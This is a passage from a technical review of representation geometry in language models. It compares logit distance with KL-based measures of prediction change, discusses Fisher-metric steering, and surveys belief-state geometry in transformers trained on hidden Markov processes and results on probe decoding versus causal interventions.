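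They also observe that each layer's update is nearly perpendicular to the existing hidden state and regard this as consistent with many features sharing the same space. But two random vectors with 4,096 entries would also be nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.012.

Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) supports part of their account with interventions. Haim and McNamee gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "Two months from March is" and changed the hidden states at one layer at a time. Shifting the starting month's hidden state towards another month affects the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, while shifting the last token's hidden state towards those of prompts with a different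 answer works mainly in the last third.

This puts a transition to forming the answer at about the depth where Lombardo and colleagues' late phase starts, although the tasks involve only months, days and hours. It doesn't test whether the earlier layers propose candidates and then choose among them.

### Alignment between neighbouring layers

Weight matrices in neighbouring layers can align in two ways. They can read from similar directions in the residual stream, or one layer can write along the direction the next one reads. In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) measured both with the absolute cosine between leading singular directions. The chance level for width d is √(2 / (πd)), or about 0.05 when d is 256.

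Jeong and colleagues trained 16-layer digit classifiers and removed one component at a time. With residual connections and a ReLU activation, neighbouring layers read from nearly the same leading direction, with an average cosine of 0.96. The cosine drops to 0.26 without the activation and to 0.36 without residual connections. They explain that residual connections send similar gradients to neighbouring layers, while the activation fixes a common set of axes, which keeps the layers from rotating relative to each other.

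Neighbouring layers can read similar directions even when what one layer writes aligns poorly with what the next one reads. With a tanh activation, the cosine is 0.85 between the directions neighbouring layers read, but 0.15 between what one layer writes and the next one reads. In a small transformer, removing the feed-forward activation reduces the similarity of neighbouring gate matrices, which control the feed-forward blocks, from 0.66 to 0.37. This changes perplexity by only about 3%, so good prediction does not seem to depend on much of this alignment.

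*Common Origins, Divergent Destinations*, presented at ICML 2026, tracked cross-layer alignment during the training of six language models from four families. Early in training, the dominant directions of neighbouring layers' feed-forward transformations align, starting near the output and spreading back towards the input. This alignment persists in the weights of Pythia and BLOOM, which use GELU, but gradually disappears in OLMo-2 and TinyLlama, which use SwiGLU. SwiGLU multiplies two transformed copies of the input together.

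*Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* attributes the split to the activation function, but the families also differ in training data and other design choices. Jeong and colleagues found similar leading directions in neighbouring layers of the finished Llama-3.1-8B, which also uses SwiGLU, so the loss may depend on which matrices and directions one compares. Comparing two models that differ only in activation function would be a better test.

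Fernando and Guitchounts used the Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B to compare the leading directions each layer writes to with those the next layer reads from. The overlap is at or near chance in all three models. This is compatible with Jeong and colleagues' result for Llama, because neighbouring layers can read from the same direction without writing to it.

One might expect the backward spread from the output if the unembedding's gradients organised the last layers first. But two layers can also be closely aligned along a direction that has little effect on the unembedding's output.

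## Distance between hidden states compared with change in the prediction

Moving a hidden state a fixed distance changes the logits most when the move is along the leading singular directions of the unembedding. Using those directions as the prediction subspace assumes that a larger change in the logits produces a larger change in the prediction. The softmax weakens that link because its output depends on which logits change.

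### Two ways to measure a change in the logits

Suppose an intervention changes the logit of token t by δₜ. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect, so Xu subtracts the average change δ̄ over all V tokens and defines the logit distance as the squared length of what remains:

D = Σ (δₜ − δ̄)²

The prediction change K is the KL divergence between the probabilities p before the intervention and p′ after it. The new log-probability of a token is

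log p′ₜ = log pₜ + δₜ − log Σ pₛ exp(δₛ)

and inserting this into the KL divergence gives

K = log Σ pₜ exp(δₜ) − Σ pₜ δₜ

For small changes, the first term is approximately the probability-weighted mean of the δₜ plus half their probability-weighted variance. The mean cancels, which leaves the Fisher term:

F = ½ Σ pₜ (δₜ − m)², where m = Σ pₜ δₜ

A variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, so D and F can both be expressed as sums over pairs of tokens, with each pair counted once:

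D = (1/V) Σ (δₜ − δₛ)²

2F = Σ pₜ pₛ (δₜ − δₛ)²

Both lines square the change in the log-odds of two tokens. Logit distance weights every pair equally, while the Fisher term weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities. A vocabulary of 50,304 tokens has about 1.27 billion pairs, but if ten tokens are plausible, only 45 of those pairs consist of two plausible tokens.

For example, a model might assign a probability of one half each to "cup" and "glass" after the text "She poured the milk into the". The table compares three ways of changing two logits by ε.

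| Change | Logit distance | Fisher term |
|---|---|---|
| "cup" up, "glass" down | 2ε² | ε²/2 |
| "cup" and "glass" both up | about 2ε² | 0 |
| One up and one down, for two tokens with a probability of one in a million each | 2ε² | 0.000001ε² |

With ε = 0.5, the first change raises the probability of "cup" from 50% to 73%. The exact KL divergence is 0.120, close to the Fisher term of 0.125. The other two changes move the logits just as far but do not change the relative odds of "cup" and "glass".

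A small logit distance guarantees a small prediction change. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the average logit distance between two models is at least twice their average KL divergence. They also prove that it is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence, where τ is a lower limit on every probability the models assign. Since τ cannot exceed 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, this factor is at least about 24 million for 50,304 tokens. Logit distance therefore sets an upper limit on the prediction change, but within that limit the shorter of two moves can have the larger effect.

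### The inner products behind the two measures

Both measures can also be calculated directly from a change δh in the normalised hidden state. Let C be the covariance of the unembedding's rows with every token counted equally, and C(p) their covariance with each token weighted by its probability. Then

D / V = δhᵀ C δh

2F = δhᵀ C(p) δh

Replacing h with Ah and the unembedding W with WA⁻¹ changes ordinary lengths and angles (see the discussion of the loss curve) but not the logits, so D and F stay the same too. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this invariance a general requirement. If rewriting the parameters changes a quantity without changing the model's function, they regard it as a property of the parameters and not of the model.

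Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had proposed an inner product for this situation. They wanted concepts that can vary independently to be perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products with d free settings, and they use the simplest:

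⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ C⁻¹ y

They call this the causal inner product, where x and y are differences between unembedding rows. Its counterpart for hidden states uses C in place of C⁻¹. Xu points out that logit distance is therefore V times the squared length of a hidden-state change under this version.

Park and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. Most pairs among 27 concepts are nearly perpendicular. They also computed a direction from male–female word pairs and added it to the final hidden state for "Long live the". With a large enough step, "queen" replaces "king" as the most likely next word. In similar contexts, adding the same direction raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changes those of "King" over "king".

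The interventions are stronger evidence than the near-perpendicular directions, because Golechha and colleagues found such directions almost everywhere they looked, including where the theory does not predict them.

The same three researchers and a fourth have since pointed out a limit of working with logit differences. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, note that the log-odds of two words can stay constant while the probabilities of both collapse, because other logits have risen. They start from the KL divergence instead. With A(h) = log Σ exp(wₜ · h), the divergence between the predictions from h and h′ is

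K = A(h′) − A(h) − ∇A(h) · (h′ − h)

This is the gap between the function A and its tangent plane at h. The gradient ∇A(h) is the probability-weighted average of the unembedding's rows, and the matrix of second derivatives is C(p). Because C(p) depends on the context, no single inner product can give the right distances everywhere.

The midpoint between two contexts depends on whether we average their hidden states or their predictions. Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, "Berlin" 0.001 and "the" 0.099, and another swaps the two cities' probabilities. Averaging the hidden states averages the logits, which gives "the" 0.62 and each city 0.19. Averaging the predictions would give each city 0.45. In real models, too, averaging the hidden states suppresses the cities and favours words that suit both contexts, such as "the" and "called".

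This affects steering, in which researchers push a hidden state towards a concept. The usual method adds the vector b of a linear probe. The 2026 paper proposes "dual steering", which takes small steps δh that solve

C(p) δh = εb

and updates C(p) after each one. It proves that, where a best solution exists, this path reaches a given probe value with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original prediction. When Gemma-3-4B is steered from "maintain" to "maintains" by the usual method, much of the probability passes through the unrelated word "to". Dual steering moves it almost directly from one verb form to the other. The usual method also works well when nearly all the probability already lies on pairs such as "maintain" and "maintains".

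The equation is hard to solve when the prediction is confident, because C(p) then has eigenvalues well above zero in very few directions. If "cup" and "glass" share all the probability, the only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue lies along the difference between their two rows, and the equation has a solution only if b lies along that difference too. Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to C(p), which makes the equation solvable for every b but brings back some dependence on ordinary length.

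### Twenty bands of singular directions

Xu measured how much logit distance and prediction change disagree in trained models. The study covers ten base models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens. Xu sorted the unembedding's singular directions by singular value and divided them into twenty bands, each with 5% of the directions.

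Xu replaced one band of the final hidden state at a time with its average over 512 of the documents, then measured the effect on the other 1,024. As controls, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces with as many dimensions as the band, and rescaled each change to match the length of the band's change.

Singular directions and lengths depend on the choice of coordinates, so Yao and colleagues' requirement applies here. Xu's coordinates largely meet it because the final normalisation's weights are folded into the unembedding. The folding matters in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, where without it, changes within the bottom band alter the prediction only 0.71 times as much as random changes do.

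Changes in the bottom band produce 0.09 to 0.29 times the logit distance of random changes of the same length, but their prediction change and their effect on the loss are several times as large in every model. They replace the most likely token in 25% to 48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes. They also reduce the share of documents in which the most likely token is correct by 3 to 20 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for random changes.

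To see where along the spectrum this happens, Xu calculated what the paper calls the consequence spectrum. For each band, it is

consequence = (F / D for the band) / (F / D for random changes)

A value of 1 means that the band changes the prediction as much per unit of logit distance as a random change does. For one singular direction, the logits change in proportion to σᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is the pattern across the vocabulary. The singular value σᵢ cancels in F / D, which leaves half the probability-weighted variance of aᵢ, so a small singular value doesn't automatically produce a high consequence.

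The consequence stays within about a factor of two of random over most of the spectrum. It rises steeply in the last few bands and peaks in the bottom one in all ten models. In one set of runs, the consequence in the bottom band was between 12 and 38. Xu also found the peak in all 56 combinations of model, text type and token position tested, which included code and two instruction-tuned models.

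### Why the smallest directions matter

A singular value is small when the vocabulary as a whole varies little along its direction, but the few likely tokens can still differ along it. To test whether they do, Xu took the difference between the unembedding rows of the two most likely tokens and calculated how much of its squared length lies in each band.

A random direction would have 5% of its squared length in the bottom band. For two tokens drawn at random, the share is about 2%, because the singular values there are small. For the two leading candidates, it is several times 5%. Most of this excess comes from word frequency. Pairs drawn according to how often the model predicts them have 7 to 11 times the share of random pairs, and the two leading candidates have only 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of these frequent pairs. So the bottom band mainly separates common tokens from each other,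 and the particular context contributes less.

Results at different softmax temperatures support this explanation. Softmax divides the logits by the temperature, so raising it evens out the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the bottom band changes the prediction 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as random changes do. At a temperature of 8, the ratio falls to between 0.09 and 0.30, which matches the ratio of the logit distances. The two formulas imply this match, because F is proportional to D when every token is equally likely.

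Replacing part of a hidden state with an average can produce a state that never occurs naturally, so Xu also copied the bottom-band component from one document to another. The most likely token for each donor document was the second most likely token for the recipient. In nine of the ten models, this closed a median of 15% to 54% of the gap between the two documents' log-odds, beyond what random replacements of the same length achieved. In Qwen3-8B the median was 13%, with a margin of error that included zero. Donors chosen at random produced no such effect in any model.

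The average effect on the loss comes mostly from a minority of documents. Xu compared each document's loss after the bottom-band change with its loss after random changes of the same length. The median difference lies between −0.13 and 0.02 nats (the unit of the loss), so the typical document is hardly affected. The tenth of documents with the largest differences accounts for 63% to 115% of the total. A figure above 100% means that the remaining documents had, on balance, a slightly lower loss after the bottom-band change than after the random ones. The loss rises mainly where the two leading candidates differ by more than 5% along the bottom band.

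### Leading directions as a prediction subspace

These results matter for measures such as Subspace PGA and the relative subspace fraction when their readout subspace consists of leading singular directions. A weight change could score at chance on these measures and still be concentrated in the bottom band, where it might determine which of the most likely tokens ranks first.

At the two layers before the final hidden state, Xu found that the bottom band holds 1.5 to 6.6 times its share of the variance, and the top band 1.3 to 3.4 times. A score based on the leading directions misses the excess at the bottom. But some of that variance may serve other purposes. Earlier studies that Xu reviews connect the bottom directions with attention sinks and with neurons that adjust the model's confidence through the final normalisation.

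Compression directly tests ranking directions by singular value. Replacing the hidden state's component along some directions with its average has the same effect as deleting those directions from the unembedding and correcting its bias. Xu deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the directions without retraining and compared four ways of choosing which to delete.

| Directions deleted | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
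| Random | baseline |
| Smallest singular values | higher than random in all ten models, by 0.11 to 1.24 nats at 20% |
| Smallest average Fisher term | lower than random in all ten models at 10% and 20%, by 0.07 to 0.28 nats at 20% |
| Smallest error in the logits on real hidden states | lower still in eight or nine of the ten models |

The last method does best even though it minimises logit distance and counts every token equally, which complicates the argument against distance. Unlike the singular values, it accounts for how widely real hidden states vary along each direction. The main fault of the singular values for compression therefore seems to be that they don't depend on the hidden states. Weighting tokens by probability is only one way to correct this.

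A subspace of leading directions does contain much that matters for prediction, though it is a mistake to treat whatever lies outside it as irrelevant. Replacing the top band's component raises the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats in nine models, at least as much as replacing the bottom band's. Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, at 0.60 nats for the top band and 0.79 for the bottom. The top band's consequence is only 0.4 to 2.4, so its effect comes from moving the logits a long way.

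A better subspace might be spanned by the leading eigenvectors of C(p) averaged over many contexts. It would include directions that separate likely tokens, regardless of those directions' singular values. Averaging would still hide differences between contexts, since a direction that separates "cup" from "glass" does not affect a choice between "is" and "are".

Xu tested only the final hidden state, where no later layer can compensate for a change. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and the texts at most 128 tokens. Xu suggests that CKA and some editing methods could also miss important changes along the smallest directions, but did not test them.

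### Earlier layers

For a small change at an earlier layer, let J be the Jacobian from that layer to the final hidden state. Then

K ≈ ½ δhᵀ G δh, where G = Jᵀ C(p) J

*FishBack* (2026) calls G the pullback Fisher metric and uses it to choose steering directions. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the formula a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence has a median of 1.000 and ranges from 0.948 to 1.224. Calculus guarantees this agreement for small enough changes, so the result mainly shows that the formula is accurate at a usable step size.

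Picozzi steered models towards the same targets along two paths, one that used G and one that used Euclidean length, and recalculated both directions after every step. The paths that used G accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL divergence. This advantage is largest in the early and middle layers and shrinks towards the output. As single interventions get larger, the measured advantage also drops from 92% to 76% of what the formula predicts.

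Simple magnitudes do better at ranking features, though not as well as G. Picozzi switched off single sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-410M 303 times. The KL divergence estimated from G has a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength alone.

These experiments show that ordinary length is a poor measure of prediction change at earlier layers. None of them repeats Xu's comparison at those layers, so they do not show which singular directions ordinary length underweights.

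Picozzi also examined the spectrum of C(p), in coordinates that make the unembedding's own spectrum flat. With eigenvalues λᵢ and a chosen threshold α, the number of directions that matter for a prediction is approximately

N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

An eigenvalue far above α adds nearly 1 to this count, and one far below it adds almost nothing. In 14 models from seven families, the token probabilities alone predict N better than a formula that also uses the unembedding's rows, though the rows do help predict how steeply the eigenvalues fall. The number of directions a given prediction uses therefore depends mostly on how many tokens are plausible, which the effective rank of the hidden states cannot show.

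### Angle and length in late layers

Haim and McNamee separated a hidden state's direction from its length in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 0.3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they calculated the distance between every pair of hidden states at a layer and the KL divergence between the corresponding predictions, averaged over both orders of each pair. They then computed the rank correlation between the distances and the divergences.

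When the hidden states all belong to the same token, a full stop at the end of each passage, both the angle and the Euclidean distance between them correlate more strongly with the KL divergence between predictions as depth increases. When the tokens vary between passages, the angle's correlation starts near zero and becomes clearly positive in the last third of the layers, while that of Euclidean distance fluctuates between negative and zero. Evidently, hidden states differ in length between tokens in ways that have little to do with the prediction.

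They then ran further interventions on their prompts about months. In one, they gave the last token's hidden state the average direction of the hidden states that lead to a different month, but kept its original length. This shifted the answer in the last third of the layers. In another, they kept the direction and changed the length to the average for the other month, which had almost no effect at any layer. Tasks with days and hours showed the same pattern.

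The length intervention is a weak test. If the hidden states for different months have similar average lengths, the intervention barely changes them, whereas replacing the whole direction changes them a lot. At the last layer the result is also nearly guaranteed, because all three models use RMSNorm, which divides out the length before the unembedding. Haim and McNamee suggest that the length acts like a temperature, making the prediction more or less confident, but their formula leaves out the final normalisation.

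It is harder to explain why replacing the direction of the starting month's hidden state has little effect even in the early layers, where adding a vector to that same hidden state works well. Haim and McNamee had predicted this, arguing that direction matters only once the model is forming its answer. But the early layers of these models also normalise their inputs, so one would expect them to respond mainly to direction too.

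Using angle instead of Euclidean distance doesn't solve the problem that Xu found. Cosine similarity measures how far a hidden state rotates, regardless of direction, so a small rotation that determines whether the model predicts "cup" or "glass" gets the same score as an equally small one that affects only implausible tokens.

### Distances between predictions across models

One can also leave the hidden states aside and measure distances between the predictions themselves. Picozzi uses the Fisher–Rao distance, which for two distributions p and q is

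2 arccos(Σ √(pₜ qₜ))

For small changes, its square is twice the KL divergence. Picozzi gave the same contexts to ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks. Picozzi then applied representational similarity analysis to the distances between their predictions.

The average agreement is 0.88 for predictions, compared with 0.62 for hidden states from the middle layer and 0.61 for those from the last layer. When Picozzi converted each prediction into probabilities for the next byte of text, agreement between models with different tokenisers was 0.91, so differences between tokenisers don't explain the high figure for predictions.

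The last layer shows the same contrast between the two geometries on a larger scale. The last hidden state fully determines the prediction, yet distances between last hidden states agree much less across models than distances between predictions do. Part of this gap could be due to differences in the coordinates of the hidden states, which can change without affecting the predictions.

If two models both come close to the true next-token probabilities, the distances between their predictions have to be similar, and Picozzi proves a bound of this kind. Good prediction is therefore enough to produce the agreement that Picozzi calls a "shared" geometry. Nielsen and colleagues showed that the hidden states behind those predictions can still be very different.

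## Models trained on data whose predictive structure is known

Researchers can calculate the geometry an ideal predictor would need for artificial sequences generated by a known random process. They then train a small model on the sequences and compare its geometry with the ideal, much as Liu and colleagues did with modular arithmetic. The same calculation is impossible for English because nobody can write down its true next-token probabilities.

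### Belief states

Most of these experiments use a hidden Markov process, which is in one of a few hidden states at each step. It emits a token with probabilities that depend on the state, then stays in that state or moves to another. An observer sees only the tokens and can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, and they contain all the information in past tokens that helps predict future ones.

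Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B, and the process keeps its current state with probability 0.9. Token 0 has a probability of 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and the observer starts with an even belief. After the observer sees a 0, Bayes' rule gives

belief in A = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The process may then switch, so the belief that it is in A for the next token is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The next token is therefore 0 with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

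Counting tokens is not enough to get the belief right. A 0 followed by a 1 leaves the belief in A at 0.43, while a 1 followed by a 0 leaves it at 0.57, because the newer token carries more information about the current state. For any hidden Markov process, the update is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where η is the belief as a row of probabilities and **1** is a column of ones. Each entry of T(x) is the probability of emitting token x and moving from one particular state to another. The denominator is the probability the observer gave to x.

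### Fitting beliefs to hidden states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looks for belief states inside transformers. Its main test uses Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the process keeps its state with probability 0.9 and emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85. A belief over the three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal.

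They trained a transformer with four layers and a width of 64, then ran every possible input through it. For each one they recorded the last layer's hidden state a and calculated the true belief b. Ordinary least squares then gave the matrix W and vector c that best satisfy

b ≈ Wa + c

The fitted points reproduced the fractal. It appeared gradually during training, and the error of the fit fell along with the loss. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression does not produce a fractal from just any hidden states.

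A linear fit could have failed. A transformer built by hand predicts another of these processes perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

### Beliefs that differ only about later tokens

In the two-state example, the probability of a 0 is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the belief in A, so the next-token distribution determines the belief. This is also true of Mess3, but not of every process.

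A simple example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. After seeing 0 and then 1, an observer knows that the random bit comes next and gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. An observer who has seen nothing yet makes the same prediction for the next token. But the first observer knows that the token after it will be 0, while the second still gives 0 and 1 equal probability.

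Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on a more complex process, in which two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution. They could not recover the beliefs from any single layer, but they could from the hidden states of all layers joined into one vector. Distances between the recovered beliefs match distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) far better than they match distances between next-token distributions (0.31). However, the longer vector makes a good fit by chance more likely, and the cross-validation described above was for Mess3, not this process.

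Such distinctions are still useful to a model trained only to predict the next token, because they can change its predictions a few tokens later. They don't need to be preserved in the last layer, because later positions use attention to read the intermediate hidden states of earlier positions, but never their final ones.

Two hidden states can give identical next-token predictions (a KL divergence of zero) and still differ in a way that is essential for later text. Every measure that depends only on the next token can miss this difference. A direction that separates the two states would appear irrelevant when measured with a readout subspace, a tuned lens or the Fisher metric at that position. Low readout alignment in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer is badly organised for prediction. A fairer test would change the hidden state and measure the effect on predictions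 at later positions as well as the current one.

### How attention approximates the update

Exact updating is sequential, since each belief depends on the one before. An attention head instead adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a belief would look like under this constraint. Each token shifts the starting belief π as if it were the only evidence, and the shifts add up:

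constrained belief = π + Σ (belief given token s alone − π)

In the two-state example, observing a 0 shifts the belief in A by 0.24. Each later step multiplies this shift by 0.8, because the state may have changed.

| Tokens seen | Exact belief in A | Constrained belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 0, 0 | 0.835 | 0.932 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.862 | 1.086 |

The sum counts overlapping evidence twice and soon exceeds 1, so a later step has to correct it. Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in one-layer transformers that they trained on versions of Mess3. The hidden states form a fractal that matches the constrained beliefs after attention, then the fractal of exact beliefs after the feed-forward block. Both shapes appear along the leading principal axes, which is stronger evidence than a regression because finding those axes requires no knowledge of the beliefs.

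The factor of 0.8 is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. In the trained models, attention weights fall with distance at the rate set by this eigenvalue, almost regardless of which tokens are present. If a process tends to switch states at every step, the eigenvalue is negative and a token's influence alternates in sign with distance. On such processes, transformers with one head captured only part of the geometry and predicted worse, because attention weights cannot be negative. Adding a second head solved the problem.

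Few results on representation geometry involve predictions this specific. However, the work covers only one layer and one family of processes, and the match weakens towards the ends of the tested range of token probabilities. It also gives no formula for the correction in the feed-forward block.

### Several processes at once

Natural text depends on many things at once, such as its topic, its grammar and who is speaking. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Transformers learn factored representations* by running five independent processes and combining their outputs into a single token at each step. There are 432 possible tokens, and the model receives only their arbitrary numbers, which don't show that each token stands for five separate outputs.

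Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional state. A joint belief about all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs take 5 × 2 = 10. In a transformer of width 120, training reduced the number of principal axes that hold 95% of the variance from about 100 to 11. The joint geometry would have required 135 axes. Models of width 480 gave similar results, so limited width does not explain the drop. The subspaces for the five processes were also nearly perpendicular.

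The output layer may account for part of this preference. The probability of a combined token is the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Three of the processes have three outputs and the other two have four, so the logits need at most 12 directions. The softmax is therefore well suited to separate beliefs about each process. In these processes, different beliefs give different distributions over the next output, so the experiment cannot show whether the model keeps distinctions that affect only later outputs.

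Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine, and this doubt affects all five beliefs together, so tracking them separately now loses information. The models' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded only later, and expanded most when the noise was strong. This resembles the collapse and expansion that Li and colleagues saw early in the pretraining of real language models, but nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

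### Beliefs that can be decoded but not used

The 2024 experiments established that beliefs can be decoded. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the same Mess3 network also uses them. They moved the hidden state along the fitted directions towards a new belief and checked whether the next-token probabilities changed as that belief implies.

The researchers compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with distributed alignment search, which selects directions by the results of interventions, not by decoding performance.

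| Method | Error in decoding beliefs | Error after intervention | Variance along the fitted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.00009 | 0.21 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The fit that decodes best has almost no effect on the output. Along each principal axis of the hidden states, a regression with penalty λ on n examples gives the weight

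weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Suppose one axis has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, while a second has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the second axis gets 20 times the weight of the first despite having almost no variance. With a penalty of λ/n = 0.01, the weights become 0.50 and 0.10.

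On inputs left out of the fit, ordinary least squares still decodes the beliefs about ten times as accurately as ridge regression, so overfitting is not the cause and cross-validation would not have revealed the problem. The softmax probably contributes to it. With three tokens, the output probabilities depend on only two directions in the hidden state. Along those directions the hidden state must encode log-probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of the belief, so a linear fit confined to them gives a distorted triangle. To get a nearly perfect triangle, the regression must use directions that do not affect the output.

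Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, where they decoded people's birth years from the hidden states of 8,000 prompts. They then replaced one person's coordinate along the fitted direction with another's. With ordinary least squares, the error in the predicted decade was 13.7, the same as without intervention. Ridge regression lowered it to 7.1 and distributed alignment search to 6.4. They chose the ridge penalty by its effect in interventions, so ridge regression alone is not guaranteed to find a direction that the model uses.

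The ridge direction has a variance of 3.8, compared with 25,570 for the longest axis of the cloud of hidden states. A model can therefore use a fitted subspace that holds very little of the variance, and finding a belief geometry in such a subspace does not mean that the hidden states as a whole have that shape.

Good decoding doesn't show that training produced the information. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 two-layer transformers on four-state processes until their loss was within 0.02 nats of the ideal. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93, but probes on an untrained transformer and probes that saw only the last four tokens did about as well. States in these processes don't last as long as those in Mess3, so recent tokens probably reveal most of the belief.

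Interventions separated the cases better. Abdullah X grouped hidden states into four clusters, then replaced a hidden state with one from either the same cluster or a different one. Replacements from a different cluster changed the prediction more than those from the same cluster, by 0.23 nats when tokens were strongly tied to states but only 0.002 nats when they were weakly tied.

A model can also predict well without updating a belief. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state process and found that its hidden states encode a window of recent tokens. The transformer's output weights nearly match those of the best linear predictor from the last eight tokens. They also gave sequences from four-state processes to 12 pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models' predictions approached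 the ideal as the sequences grew longer, but no single known algorithm matched them in every setting. Dai and colleagues could decode information from these models' earlier layers that the later computation bypassed.

### Geometry from word statistics

Language models represent the months of the year as a circle and historical years as a curved line. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from how often words occur near each other. They start with word embedding models, which learn one fixed vector per word from a table whose entries are approximately

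log(P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)))

P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their individual frequencies. Earlier work had shown that such models learn the table's leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's magnitude.

Karkada and colleagues also assume symmetry, meaning that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them. For example, with the four seasons, the entry might be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. After centring, the eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The two equal eigenvalues belong to a cosine and a sine wave around the year, which place the seasons in order at the corners of a square and together account for 95% of the variance.

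With twelve months, the square becomes a circle, and higher-frequency waves add smaller ripples. If the entries fall off exponentially with distance, the variance along a wave of frequency k is proportional to 1 / (1 + σ²k²), where σ sets how slowly they fall. The spectral exponent therefore approaches 2 at high frequencies. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The lowest-frequency waves have the most variance, which is why a linear probe can recover a date from a few principal axes.

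They tested these predictions on word embeddings from Wikipedia and on the hidden states of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. Months and years form the predicted shapes in both. The leading axes for the 48 contiguous US states vary slowly across the map, as they do in a separate text embedding model. For the states, they left out Gemma's leading axis because it reflected how many tokens a state's name takes. The word embeddings for years have kinks around the two world wars, when the symmetry fails. "May" sits off the circle of months because of its other meaning, but moves towards it in Gemma when the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

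Removing all information about which months occur together did not destroy the circle of months in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, so the months' positions can be recovered through them. A few seasonal words were enough to restore the order, while number words such as "seventeen" did not help.

This is a good explanation of where the shapes come from, and it implies they are less specific to next-token prediction. Word embedding models learn from neighbours on both sides and ignore word order, yet they develop the same circle. The proofs cover only these simpler models. For Gemma, the evidence is a close match in shape, without a test of whether the circle affects the model's predictions.

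### From artificial sequences to natural text

Researchers don't know what the hidden states behind natural text are, how many there are or how they change. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a full belief about these states would need more dimensions than any realistic model has, so a language model could hold it only in compressed form. One possible compression is to keep a separate belief about each factor.

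In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) supplied the missing ground truth by adding a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its hidden states along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the current direction stayed active with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to a neighbour. Jerpelea could calculate Gemma's token probabilities under each direction, and therefore the ideal belief about which direction was active.

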